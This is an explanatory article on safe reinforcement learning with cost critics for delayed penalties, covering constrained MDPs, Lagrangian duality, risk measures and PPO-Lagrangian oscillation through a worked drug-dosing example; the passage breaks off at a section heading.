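# Safe reinforcement learning with cost value functions for delayed penalties

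## What is a delayed penalty, and why give it its own value function?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and observing the results, without being given the right answers. After each step the agent receives a number, the reward, and it learns to maximise the total reward. Engineers apply the method to robots, communication networks, games and language models. Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that must also avoid doing harm. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) describes its goal as maximising reward while satisfying safety constraints, both during training and after deployment.

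A delayed penalty is harm that comes to light many steps after the decision that caused it. Harm is easiest to deal with when it is immediate, as when a robot arm hits a table and the bad signal arrives at the same moment as the bad movement. When the penalty is delayed, the immediate feedback on a harmful action can be the same as the feedback on a harmless one, or better.

Two standard cases of delayed harm are both called "toxicity". In the first, toxicity means abusive text. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) defined a toxic comment for crowdworkers as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that would probably make the reader leave a discussion. A language model writes such a comment one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token is a decision. "You people are always" can end in "welcome here" or in an insult, so a judge needs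 the finished text to know whether to penalise it. *Successor Features for Efficient Multisubject Controlled Text Generation* (2023) describes a method by Cao and colleagues whose training signal is −1 when the text reaches an undesired ending and 0 on every other step. A bad comment of forty tokens therefore receives thirty-nine zeros and then one penalty.

In the second case, toxicity means injury by a drug. A dose can help a patient this week and injure an organ several weeks later, after the treatment is over. The delay occurs because the injury takes time to develop, whereas with text nobody can judge the harm before the end. In the meantime, the patient may take other medicines or fall ill for unrelated reasons, so there is some doubt about the cause of even a clear injury.

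One safeguard in the drug case is a maximum dose at every step, which Kushwaha and colleagues list as an example of an instantaneous constraint. This cap is easy to enforce, but whoever sets it must already know which doses cause injury. Learning that from delayed injuries is harder than enforcing a cap.

### States, actions, policies and returns

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step, the agent is in a state (a description of the situation) and chooses an action. The environment (everything outside the agent) responds with a reward and a new state. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a dosing agent, the state might be the patient's measurements and the doses already given.

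That last item matters because the standard theory assumes that the state contains everything about the past that bears on the future (the Markov property). If the description of the patient left out last week's dose, no calculation from that description could predict the injury the dose is about to cause. Delayed penalties strain this assumption more than immediate ones do, because the relevant fact may be old.

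A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state, possibly at random. "Always give the low dose" is a policy, and so is "give the high dose to one patient in five, chosen at random".

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onward. Usually it is a discounted sum,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0 the agent cares only about the next reward; near 1 it looks far ahead. A factor below 1 also keeps the sum finite when a task never ends, though it shrinks late costs along with late rewards.

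The action with the highest immediate reward can lead to a lower return. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a drone that serves a dense cluster of network users while its battery runs down. Staying there earns the most reward now, but leaving to recharge may earn more in total because the drone can't serve anyone once its battery is dead.

To choose well, the agent therefore needs a value function, which predicts the return. V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows a given policy. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average behaviour in that state.

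### The cost signal and its value functions

Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal next to the reward. The cost, c, records harm, and the agent has to keep its expected total under a limit, the cost budget d. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) sets this up as a constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP: a sequential decision problem with a reward to maximise and one or more costs, each with its own limit. The paper then defines value functions for the costs by analogy with those for reward. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) writes them out, and in slightly simplified notation they are:

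V_C(s) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting in s and following the policy

Q_C(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …], starting in s, taking a first, then following the policy

A_C(s, a) = Q_C(s, a) − V_C(s)

E is the expected value, the average over all possible random outcomes. V_C and Q_C are cost value functions, and A_C is the cost advantage. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses the same definitions, obtaining all three by replacing reward with cost in the reward versions.

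A positive cost advantage means that an action brings more future cost than the policy's average in that state. As Bista notes, training should make such actions less likely, while making actions with a positive reward advantage more likely.

Nobody can calculate V_C or Q_C exactly outside small textbook problems. A cost critic is a learned estimate of either one, usually a neural network. It is easy to confuse with a cost model, which is trained to assign a cost to a finished text based on how harmful it is. While the text is still being generated, the cost critic predicts how much of that cost is to come.

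For many harms, the cost is 1 if the bad event happens and 0 otherwise. If the event can happen at most once and there is no discounting, the expected total cost is the probability of the event, which makes the budget easy to interpret. Researchers often use this scheme. *SafeExplorer* (2026) runs its two constrained baselines with a cost of 1 when an episode (one complete run of the task) ends in an unhealthy state, no cost when it only runs out of time, and a limit of 0.05. Ignoring discounting, this limit allows about one failure in twenty episodes.

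### The dose example

Suppose a patient arrives at step 0 and the agent must choose between two doses. The high dose brings an immediate benefit of 10, and the low dose an immediate benefit of 6. Five steps later, drug toxicity may appear, with probability 0.30 after the high dose and 0.05 after the low one. Toxicity incurs a cost of 1. The agent makes no decisions in between. The cost budget is 0.10, and there is no discounting (γ = 1).

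Since the cost is either 1 or 0, Q_C at step 0 is the chance of toxicity: 0.30 for the high dose and 0.05 for the low dose. A policy that always gives the high dose has an expected cost of three times the budget. Always giving the low dose uses half the budget and gives up 4 units of benefit per patient.

Now take the policy that gives the high dose one time in five:

V_C = 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.06 + 0.04 = 0.10

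This policy meets the budget exactly, and its expected benefit is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.8. Subtracting V_C from each Q_C gives the cost advantages.

| Dose at step 0 | Benefit | Q_C | A_C under the one-in-five policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Low | 6 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Weighted by how often the policy chooses each dose, the two advantages cancel (0.2 × 0.20 = 0.8 × 0.05), as advantages always do.

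Of a thousand patients treated under this policy, two hundred get the high dose, and about sixty of them suffer toxicity. The other eight hundred get the low dose, and about forty of them suffer toxicity. In total, about one in ten patients is injured, so the policy meets the budget on average. However, each patient who gets the high dose still faces a risk of 0.30, which the condition V_C ≤ d allows.

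### How a late cost reaches an early step

The total cost from now on equals the cost at this step plus the total cost from the next step on. Taking expectations on both sides gives the Bellman equation for cost:

V_C(s) = E[c + γV_C(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state, and the average is over both the policy's choice of action and the environment's response. For a fixed first action a, the corresponding value is Q_C(s, a) = E[c + γV_C(s′)]. So the value of a state depends on the value of the next state, and so on, up to the step at which the cost occurs.

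In the dose example, a patient who has had the high dose has a 0.30 chance of toxicity at step 5, so V_C there is 0.30. At step 4, the immediate cost is 0 and the next state's value is 0.30, so V_C is also 0.30. The same calculation gives 0.30 at steps 3, 2 and 1. At step 0, the high dose also has an immediate cost of 0, so its Q_C of 0.30 comes entirely from the next state's value.

A learner that does not know the probabilities has two basic ways of estimating these values. It can wait until each patient's outcome is in and average the totals; this is the Monte Carlo method. Or it can adjust its estimate after every single step, moving the estimate for the present state part of the way towards

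c + γ × (current estimate for the next state)

This second method is temporal-difference learning, TD for short. The practice of correcting one estimate with the help of another is bootstrapping.

Suppose all estimates start at 0, each update moves an estimate halfway to its target, and the first high-dose patient suffers toxicity at step 5. Only the estimate for step 5 changes, from 0 to 0.5. The estimates for the earlier steps stay at 0 because each was updated before the toxicity occurred, using the next step's estimate, which was still 0. When a second high-dose patient passes from step 4 to step 5, the estimate for step 4 moves halfway to 0.5, reaching 0.25. The third patient raises the estimate for step 3 to 0.125. The estimate for the high dose itself first rises above 0 with the sixth patient, to about 0.016.

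This can happen even if none of patients two to six is injured, because each update passes some of the effect of the one injury back to an earlier stored estimate. The effect is small at first, but with many more patients, and with update steps that shrink at a suitable rate, the estimate settles at 0.30.

Bootstrapping needs six patients here to learn what Monte Carlo would have recorded after one, but it helps when different histories pass through the same states. Suppose a blood test at step 3 often turns abnormal before an injury, and the cost critic has already learned this from patients on other treatments. Then a single abnormal test after a high dose is enough to start raising the estimates for earlier steps, two steps before anyone could observe an injury. However, the estimate at step 0 depends on other estimates, which may be wrong.

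Current methods still train cost critics this way. *BCPPO* (2026) uses one network to predict future reward from a state and another to predict future cost. It also trains a set of cost critics, which score state-action pairs, on standard TD targets.

### Why keep two critics?

If we subtract the cost from the reward and train one critic on the result, we can't tell from a treatment's value how much harm it includes. In the dose example, the critic would learn 10 − 0.30 = 9.70 for the high dose and 6 − 0.05 = 5.95 for the low dose, so the high dose would win easily. It would also have the same value as a harmless treatment with a benefit of 9.70.

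A heavier weight on the cost would change the ranking, but someone has to choose it. Bista gives the example of a collision penalty of −100. An agent may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, if the designer set the wrong scale for the penalty, or if the value function extrapolates badly to situations the agent has rarely encountered.

With a separate cost critic, the size of the benefit does not affect the estimate of harm. If the high dose brought a benefit of 20, the combined value would rise to 19.70, but Q_C would stay at 0.30.

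Separate critics also let the hospital check whether a policy meets its limit. The one-in-five policy has V_C = 0.10, which the hospital can compare directly with its budget. Its combined value is 6.8 − 0.10 = 6.70, and the hospital can't recover the 0.10 from that number alone.

The limit can also change without a new definition of harm. If the hospital tightens the budget to 0.08, Q_C is still 0.30 for the high dose and 0.05 for the low one, but the share of high doses has to fall from 20% to 12%. In a problem with further decisions after the first, a new policy would also change the later steps, so the cost critic would need more training even though the cost signal stayed the same.

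Many methods combine the reward and cost estimates when they update the policy, weighting cost by an adjustable Lagrange multiplier, λ. This need not distort the estimates. *BCPPO*, for example, adds a penalty for disagreement among its cost critics to the policy update but leaves that penalty out of the critics' learning targets.

Hospitals can rarely say once and for all how much benefit outweighs one injury, and a limit on the injury rate is usually easier to state and defend. If a hospital could settle on that amount, reward minus weighted cost would fully express its aims, and a single critic would be better because a second network would only add another source of error. Checking a policy against the limit also depends on the accuracy of the cost critic. If the critic wrongly estimates the risk of the high dose at 0.10, a policy that gives everyone the high dose will appear to meet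 the limit.

### Where the probabilities come from

The dose example assumes the numbers 0.30 and 0.05. In practice they must be estimated, often from records of past treatment, and three more terms help describe how those estimates can go wrong. A counterfactual is what would have happened in the same case had another action been taken, such as whether a patient injured after the high dose would have escaped injury on the low one. Records can't show this, because each patient gets only one of the two doses at step 0. The behaviour policy is the policy that produced the records, often a human one, such as the prescribing habits of a hospital's doctors. A confounder is something that influenced both the recorded decision and the outcome, and it is hidden if the records leave it out.

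Frailty is a likely confounder here. If the doctors gave the high dose mainly to robust patients, who tolerate it better, and did not record frailty, toxicity might follow only 15% of the recorded high doses. A cost critic trained on those records would then estimate Q_C for the high dose at about 0.15, half its true value for patients in general.

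## What does a cost limit do that a fixed penalty cannot?

In the dose example, the hospital wants as much benefit as possible from a policy whose expected cost is at most 0.10. To state the general problem, write π for a policy, J_R(π) for its expected return from the start of the task, and J_C(π) for its expected total cost. A constrained Markov decision process poses this problem:

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

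A policy that keeps within the budget, or within every budget if there are several, is feasible.

A simpler alternative to a cost limit is to fix a penalty per unit of cost, subtract the penalty from the reward, and run ordinary reinforcement learning on the result. This is enough for some aims. Knowing how to solve the constrained problem exactly helps show when it isn't enough.

### The problem as a linear programme

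A linear programme maximises a weighted sum of unknown quantities while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Computers solve such problems quickly. The constrained problem does not have this form if the unknowns are the policy's action probabilities, because over several steps those probabilities multiply together. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, used different unknowns: how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. With discounting, this frequency (the occupancy measure) is

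x(s, a) = (1 − γ)(P₀ + γP₁ + γ²P₂ + …)

where Pₜ is the probability that at step t the agent is in state s and takes action a. The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. The problem is now to

maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a), subject to Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ)d

The frequencies also have to be ones that some policy could produce. So for every state s,

Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

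where μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, and P(s | s′, a′) is the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The left side is how often the agent is in s, and the right side is how often it gets there. To recover the policy, divide x(s, a) by the total frequency of s.

The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) derives these equations and proves that for any policy that uses the whole history, some policy that uses only the present state has the same frequencies, so remembering the past brings no advantage. The factor 1 − γ in the cost limit is easy to omit. Kushwaha and colleagues include it in the definition of x but leave it out of the limit, which would make the limit a hundred times too large at γ = 0.99.

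The dose example ends after a few steps and has no discounting, so plain probabilities will do. There is one decision. If p is the share of patients who get the high dose, then

benefit = 10p + 6(1 − p) = 6 + 4p

cost = 0.30p + 0.05(1 − p) = 0.05 + 0.25p

More high doses always bring more benefit, so the hospital should raise p until the cost reaches 0.10. The cost reaches 0.10 at p = 0.2, the one-in-five policy, which has a benefit of 6.8.

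### Why the best policy may be random

An ordinary decision problem always has an optimal policy that is deterministic, but with a cost limit, the only optimal policy may be random. A linear programme has a best solution at a corner of the region its constraints allow. Without the limit, the corners here are the two deterministic policies, p = 0 and p = 1. The limit rules out everything above p = 0.2 and so creates a new corner there.

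Kushwaha and colleagues mention random policies in connection with multiple constraints, but one constraint is enough, as the dose example shows. The amount of randomness stays small in larger problems. At a corner, the number of non-zero frequencies is at most the number of equations plus the number of binding limits. Each state the agent visits has at least one non-zero frequency, so with a single cost limit, at most one state can have a second action.

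Many people will still dislike the lottery. If a patient suffers toxicity after a high dose, "the computer drew a random number" is a poor explanation. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* raises this problem of accountability for websites and self-driving cars, but also gives two drawbacks of banning randomness. The best deterministic policy can be far worse than the best random one, although the loss here is small (6 against 6.8). Checking whether any deterministic policy meets the limits is also NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly for every large problem.

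The same post points out that the best policy in a state can depend on where other runs of the task begin. Suppose that half of the hospital's patients now arrive with a complaint whose treatment carries no risk of toxicity. The average cost over all patients must still be at most 0.10, so the other half can now have an average cost of 0.20. Solving 0.05 + 0.25p = 0.20 gives p = 0.6. Patients with the original complaint are now three times as likely to get the high dose, although neither they nor the drug has changed.

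### The price of a unit of cost

The Lagrangian brings the cost limit into the objective:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the penalty per unit of cost and is never negative. A positive λ lowers L when a policy's cost exceeds the limit d and raises L when the cost is below d. For a fixed λ, maximising L is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc, since λd is the same for all policies.

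Let g(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches with multiplier λ. It can't be lower than the best constrained return, because L subtracts no penalty from the return of a policy that meets the cost limit, and may add a bonus if the policy stays below it. So for every λ ≥ 0, g(λ) is an upper bound on the return the hospital can achieve within the limit (weak duality). The dual problem is to find the λ that gives the lowest bound.

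For the dose example, the bound is the better dose's score plus 0.10λ:

| λ | High dose: 10 − 0.30λ | Low dose: 6 − 0.05λ | Bound g(λ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| 10 | 7 | 5.5 | 8 |
| 16 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

The bound is lowest at λ = 16, where the doses tie. There it equals 5.2 + 16 × 0.10 = 6.8, which is also the benefit of the one-in-five policy. Strong duality holds when the lowest bound equals the best constrained return, as it does here.

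Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that strong duality holds for discounted problems if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the budget. The low dose, with its cost of 0.05, satisfies the second condition, known as Slater's condition. The proof relies on the frequencies from the linear programme. For any two policies, a third has frequencies halfway between theirs, so its cost and return are also halfway between theirs. The curve of the best achievable return against the budget therefore never bends upwards, which is the shape strong duality requires. For total costs, Altman, in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, also found no gap between the linear programme and its dual, under suitable conditions.

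The guarantee weakens when the policy is a neural network, because a network can't represent every policy. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (2024) notes that strong duality does not hold in general for parametrised policies. Paternain and colleagues showed that the duality gap is small if the network can closely approximate any policy. But if its action probabilities are off by ε, their bound on the error in the frequencies is ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. This matters for delayed penalties, which count for little unless γ is near 1.

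*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the best λ a shadow price, the rate at which the best result would improve if the limit were relaxed. Raising the hospital's limit from 0.10 to 0.11 allows p = 0.24 and increases the benefit by 0.16 (16 × 0.01) to 6.96. So at the margin the hospital gives up 16 units of benefit for each injury it prevents. If the limit were above 0.30, it would no longer matter, and the shadow price would be 0.

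### Why no fixed penalty gives the best mix

As the table above also shows, if the hospital keeps the penalty fixed below 16, the high dose scores higher and every patient gets it, while any fixed penalty above 16 gives every patient the low dose. At exactly 16, every mixture scores 5.2, including the policy that gives everyone the high dose and uses three times the budget. The scores therefore give a learner no reason to give the high dose to one patient in five rather than to all of them.

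*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a monitoring task with three places. The agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two outer places, and otherwise as much time as possible at a base between them. From the base it must move to one of the outer places; from there it can stay or return. Choosing each available move with equal probability meets both requirements. If the agent gets a fixed reward for each place, it either returns to the base as often as it can or settles permanently at one outer place. When the rewards are all equal, every policy earns the same total. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) treats constrained problems as part of a larger class of goals that no fixed reward on states and actions can capture.

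One solution is to keep changing the penalty weight λ. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues raise λ while a requirement is unmet and lower it otherwise, and the policy treats the current λ as part of the state. In the dose example, such an agent would switch between giving only high doses and only low ones, with about a fifth of doses high in the long run. They proved that the long-run averages meet the limits and that the reward comes close to the best possible. But stopping the process and keeping the current policy doesn't work, because that policy may be one of the two extremes. Averaging the policies over time recovers the right mix, but this is awkward with neural networks.

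The effect of a fixed penalty also depends on the scale of the reward. Suppose the hospital chose a penalty of 20, which gives everyone the low dose, and a better drug then raised the benefit of the high dose from 10 to 20. The two doses would now tie at λ = 14/0.25 = 56, so with the old penalty every patient would get the high dose and the injury rate would rise from 5% to 30%. A cost budget of 0.10 would still allow only one high dose in five.

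At a deeper level, the mismatch arises because no single reward can express the hospital's preferences. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) works out which preferences a single reward can express. One requirement is independence: someone who prefers A to B must also prefer a lottery between A and C to the same lottery with B in place of A. The hospital's preferences break this rule. If all patients must get the same dose, the hospital prefers the low one, because the high one would exceed the budget. But it would rather give a fifth of patients the high dose and the rest the low dose than give everyone the low dose.

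This can be used to argue against budgets. If the high dose is worse than the low dose, it seems odd that giving it to some patients is an improvement. A defender can reply that the budget limits the hospital's overall injury rate and does not rank doses for one patient. Which side is right depends on whether the limit is a real requirement or a rough substitute for a value someone could have put on an injury.

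### When a penalty is enough

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, argue that a single reward suffices if the penalty is well chosen. They consider tasks that end in either a safe or an unsafe state, and they define a safe policy as one that makes the probability of an unsafe ending as small as possible. Their Minmax penalty is the reward to give on reaching an unsafe ending:

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) × D/C}

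R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D, the diameter, is the longest expected time any policy takes to end the task. C, the controllability, is the smallest difference a change of policy makes to the probability of a safe ending. So the penalty has to be larger in long tasks and in tasks where actions have little effect on safety.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues give a proof that the optimal policy is safe whenever the unsafe reward is below this value. They also state that the optimal policy is unsafe with any smaller penalty, which can't hold for every task. In the dose example, rewards lie between 0 and 10, the outcome comes after five steps, and C is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The formula gives −10 × 5/0.25 = −200, although a penalty of 17 is enough to make the low dose the better choice. The formula is therefore better read as giving a cautious value that works for any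 rewards in that range. An overly cautious value can slow learning, as larger penalties did in their grid-world experiments.

D and C are hard to measure, so their algorithm estimates the Minmax penalty from the lowest and highest values the agent has seen or predicted so far. They tested it on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without touching hazards, where any collision ends the episode. They compared it with two constrained methods, Constrained Policy Optimization and a method with a Lagrange multiplier, both with a cost limit of 0. The constrained methods kept colliding fairly often. The agent with the Minmax penalty had far fewer collisions but collected less reward.

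This is good evidence that a learned penalty can work better than constrained training when the aim is no collisions. It is weaker evidence against cost limits in general. Costs can't be negative, so no policy can have a cost strictly below a limit of 0. Slater's condition therefore fails, and the usual guarantee of a finite best multiplier no longer applies. Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that 0 was the best limit they found for the constrained methods. A policy that keeps colliding has also failed to meet that limit, so the fault lies in the training.

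The safest policy can differ from the most beneficial policy within a cost limit. Always giving the low dose is the safest dosing policy, with a cost of 0.05 and a benefit of 6. A cost limit of 0.10 permits a benefit of 6.8, with one high dose in five and low doses for the rest. If no treatment is also an option, with no benefit and no toxicity, the safest policy is to treat nobody. Any penalty above 120 produces that policy, since the low dose's benefit minus its penalty is 6 − 0.05 × 120 = 0 at a penalty of 120. The cost limit of 0.10 still leads to the same mix of high and low doses.

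A cost limit and a fixed penalty also differ when the budget is impossible to meet. If the only option were a low dose with a toxicity risk of 0.12, the constrained problem would have no solution, while a large penalty would still lead to the low dose. The low dose may be the best choice, but someone should probably know that it exceeds the budget.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that their method covers only harms that end the task and treats all of them as equally bad. If the hospital's harms fit that description and it wants the fewest possible injuries, a large enough penalty gives it the right policy, and it doesn't have to choose a budget.

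### What an expected-cost limit leaves out

Very different patterns of harm can have the same average cost. Suppose one drug gives half its patients a mild rash, and another kills one patient in a thousand. If each rash has a cost of 0.2 and each death a cost of 100, both drugs have an expected cost of 0.10 per patient and meet the hospital's budget.

Other limits depend on the whole distribution of Z, the total cost in one run of the task. A chance constraint limits how often Z may exceed some level z:

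P(Z > z) ≤ α

With z = 1 and α = 0.0005, the constraint allows the drug that causes rashes and rules out the one that sometimes kills. With α = 0.01, it allows both. It also treats all costs above z the same, so a death with a cost of 100 counts as much as an injury with a cost of 2.

Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, does take the size into account. It is the average cost in the worst fraction α of cases, and one formula for it is

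CVaR_α(Z) = the minimum over t of t + E[max(Z − t, 0)]/α

For the drug that sometimes kills, the worst 1% of cases are ten patients in every thousand. One has a cost of 100 and the other nine have none, so the CVaR is 10.

| Measure | Drug that causes rashes | Drug that sometimes kills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| P(Z > 1) | 0 | 0.001 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 0.2 | 10 |
| Largest possible cost | 0.2 | 100 |

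Papers do not always use "CVaR" in this sense. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, uses "CVaR constraint" for a limit on E[max(Z − z, 0)], the average excess over a fixed level z across all runs. For the drug that sometimes kills, this average is 0.099 at z = 1, a hundredth of the CVaR.

Kushwaha and colleagues note that such risk measures usually break the linear structure that makes the standard problem tractable. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) recovers part of this structure by fixing the extra variable t first. This turns the risk-averse problem into one about ordinary expected sums, so the theorem of Paternain and colleagues applies if Slater's condition holds. However, the formula in the 2025 paper's proof acts on the reward at each step, so it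 controls bad steps but can miss a run whose small harms add up.

These refinements change little in the dose example, because a limit on the probability of injury is already a chance constraint. They matter when injuries differ in severity or can happen more than once.

### Keeping every single run within a limit

The strictest limit applies to each patient separately. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) requires that, with probability 1, the cost so far never exceeds a budget B. No policy for the dose example can meet this limit with B below 1, because even the low dose injures some patients. The limit makes more sense for a cost the agent can control, such as the amount of drug in the body.

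In a new example, a patient makes two visits. The first treatment leaves either 1 or 3 units of a drug in the patient's body, with equal probability, and a blood test measures the amount. At the second visit, a high dose adds 2 units and gives a benefit of 10, while a low dose adds 1 unit and gives a benefit of 6. No patient may ever have more than 4 units in their body.

The high dose is safe for a patient with 1 unit but not for a patient with 3. A policy that ignores the test result therefore has to give everyone the low dose, for a benefit of 6. A policy that uses the result can give half of the patients the high dose, which raises the average benefit to 8. An expected-cost limit of 4 would allow the high dose for everyone, because the average total would be 2 + 2 = 4, even though half of the patients would end up with 5 units.

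The remedy is to add the cost accumulated so far to the state. McMahan and Zhu start from an accumulated cost of 0 and find every pair of state and accumulated cost that the agent can reach. In each pair, they allow only actions whose cost is certain to fit within the remaining budget. This gives an ordinary decision problem that any standard method can solve. The planner must still look ahead, because an action allowed now may leave no allowed action later. Unlike an expected-cost limit, this kind of limit never needs a random policy.

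But choosing actions under such a budget is computationally harder. It includes the knapsack problem (packing the most valuable items under a weight limit), so it is NP-hard even with one state and two actions. The method is fast when costs come in coarse units, because it then has few possible totals to track. When costs are finely graded, McMahan and Zhu round them and accept that the total may slightly exceed the budget.

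Jiang and colleagues use the same enlarged state for softer limits. They penalise only the runs whose total cost exceeds the limit, whereas a Lagrangian penalty applies to every run that has any cost. In their example, the limit is 4, and the agent can take a route with reward 8 and cost 5 or one with reward 3 and cost 3. The Lagrangian penalty had to reach 2.6 per unit before the agent mostly took the lower-cost route, compared with 1.1 for the selective penalty.

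When penalties are delayed, the spent cost can be misleading. A patient who had a high dose at step 0 still has a spent cost of 0 at step 4, just like a patient who had the low dose. The state can include the amount of drug in the body immediately, but it can't include an injury that has not appeared yet, so the agent needs a forecast from a cost critic.

### Who sets the budget?

The hospital has to choose the cost limit d, because the mathematics doesn't determine it. If the hospital set d to zero, it could treat nobody, since both doses carry some risk. Even a limit of 0.04 would leave at least one patient in five untreated, because giving the other four the low dose would already reach it (0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04). Untreated patients also come to harm, and a cost signal that records only drug toxicity leaves that harm out. A limit of zero is easier to defend when the agent can avoid the harm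 and still do its job, as when a robot arm must never use enough force to break itself.

The value of λ can help with the choice because it makes the trade-off explicit. In the dose example, λ is 16 for every budget between 0.05 and 0.30. A hospital that values preventing an injury at more than 16 units of benefit should never give the high dose, and one that values it at less should give it to everyone. No hospital that is willing to name a value would strictly prefer the mixed, one-in-five policy. That policy makes sense for a hospital that can't agree on a value or has to meet an injury rate set by a regulator.

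Who bears the risk also matters. Patients assigned the high dose by lottery face six times the risk of the others, though they also benefit more, and some would choose it if asked. Letting patients choose would be fairer than a lottery, but the hospital could exceed its budget if too many chose the high dose. Neither a limit on the average nor a limit on CVaR can resolve this conflict.

The unit of the budget needs as much attention as its size. Even a limit of one abusive reply in a hundred thousand permits a thousand abusive replies a day from a chatbot that sends a hundred million. If usage doubles, the number of people insulted can double without exceeding the budget. Whoever sets d therefore has to decide whether it limits the risk per decision, the risk to each person, or the total harm done.

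## How is a policy trained with a cost critic?

The usual baseline for training a policy that meets the hospital's budget is PPO-Lagrangian. It combines a Lagrange multiplier with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural-network policy in many small steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that adding the multiplier takes few changes to the code, but that training can then oscillate.

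### One round of PPO-Lagrangian

Training repeats the same round many times:

1. Run the current policy and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.
2. Fit the reward critic and the cost critic to these records.
3. Use the critics to estimate the reward advantage A_R and the cost advantage A_C of each recorded action, and combine them into A_R − λA_C.
4. Make actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and the others less likely.
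5. Set λ to max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)), where J_C is the average total cost in the records and η is the multiplier's learning rate.

In step 4, PPO limits how much the policy can change. It divides the new probability of each recorded action by the old one. Once this ratio has moved more than ε from 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not increase the objective. With ε = 0.2, an action with a probability of 0.5 can rise to about 0.6 in one round.

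Suppose training in the dose example starts with λ = 0 and a policy that gives half of the patients the high dose (p = 0.5). The expected benefit is 8 and the expected cost is 0.175, which is already over the budget of 0.10. The high dose has A_R = 10 − 8 = 2 and A_C = 0.30 − 0.175 = 0.125. With λ at 0 the cost has no influence, so the policy moves towards more high doses. Then the multiplier rises. With η = 20, it becomes

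λ = 0 + 20 × (0.175 − 0.10) = 1.5

At p = 0.5, the high dose's combined advantage would now be 2 − 1.5 × 0.125 ≈ 1.81, which is still positive. It changes sign only at λ = 16, the shadow price.

Step 5 uses recorded costs rather than the critic's predictions, which gives some protection against a bad critic. A critic that estimates the high dose's risk at 0.15 instead of 0.30 still ranks it as the more harmful dose. The recorded injuries keep raising λ until the policy changes, although the doses now tie at λ = 40. But the records must run long enough to include the injuries. If an engineer cuts every trajectory off after step 3, J_C is 0 and λ never rises. If an injury takes weeks to appear, the hospital must either wait weeks between updates of λ or use the costs of an older policy.

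### Slow correction, overshoot and oscillation

Suppose training runs for many rounds with no errors in the estimates, and the share of high doses rises by 0.1 in each round where the high dose has the positive combined advantage and falls by 0.1 in each round where the low dose does.

| Round | Share of high doses | Expected cost | λ during the policy update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0 |
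| 4 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 16.5 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 0.20 | 29.5 |
| 15 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 34.5 |
| 17 | 0 | 0.05 | 34 |
| 36 | 0 | 0.05 | 15 |

λ takes six updates to pass 16, and by then everyone gets the high dose. The policy then starts to improve, but λ keeps rising as long as the cost is over budget and ends up at more than twice its correct value. It falls by only 1 per round, because giving everyone the low dose leaves only 0.05 of the budget unused, and nobody gets the high dose for twenty rounds.

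After that, training settles into an eighteen-round cycle in which the share of high doses climbs from 0 to 0.6 and falls back. The share averages exactly 0.2 over a full cycle, but the policy exceeds the budget in seven of the eighteen rounds.

In simple simulated tasks reported in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, policies trained with a large starting λ of 1,000 met the cost limit but could earn much less reward. A large starting value also doesn't rule out violations later in training. In one task with a four-legged robot, the multiplier method roughly kept to the limit until the robot learned to run, at around the 350th iteration. The cost then spiked because λ had grown more slowly than was needed to enforce the limit.

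*A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) describes the Lagrangian policy as safe only asymptotically, with little assurance that the policies used during training are safe. Even asymptotic safety depends on training converging, which it doesn't do in the cycle above.

### Making the multiplier respond faster

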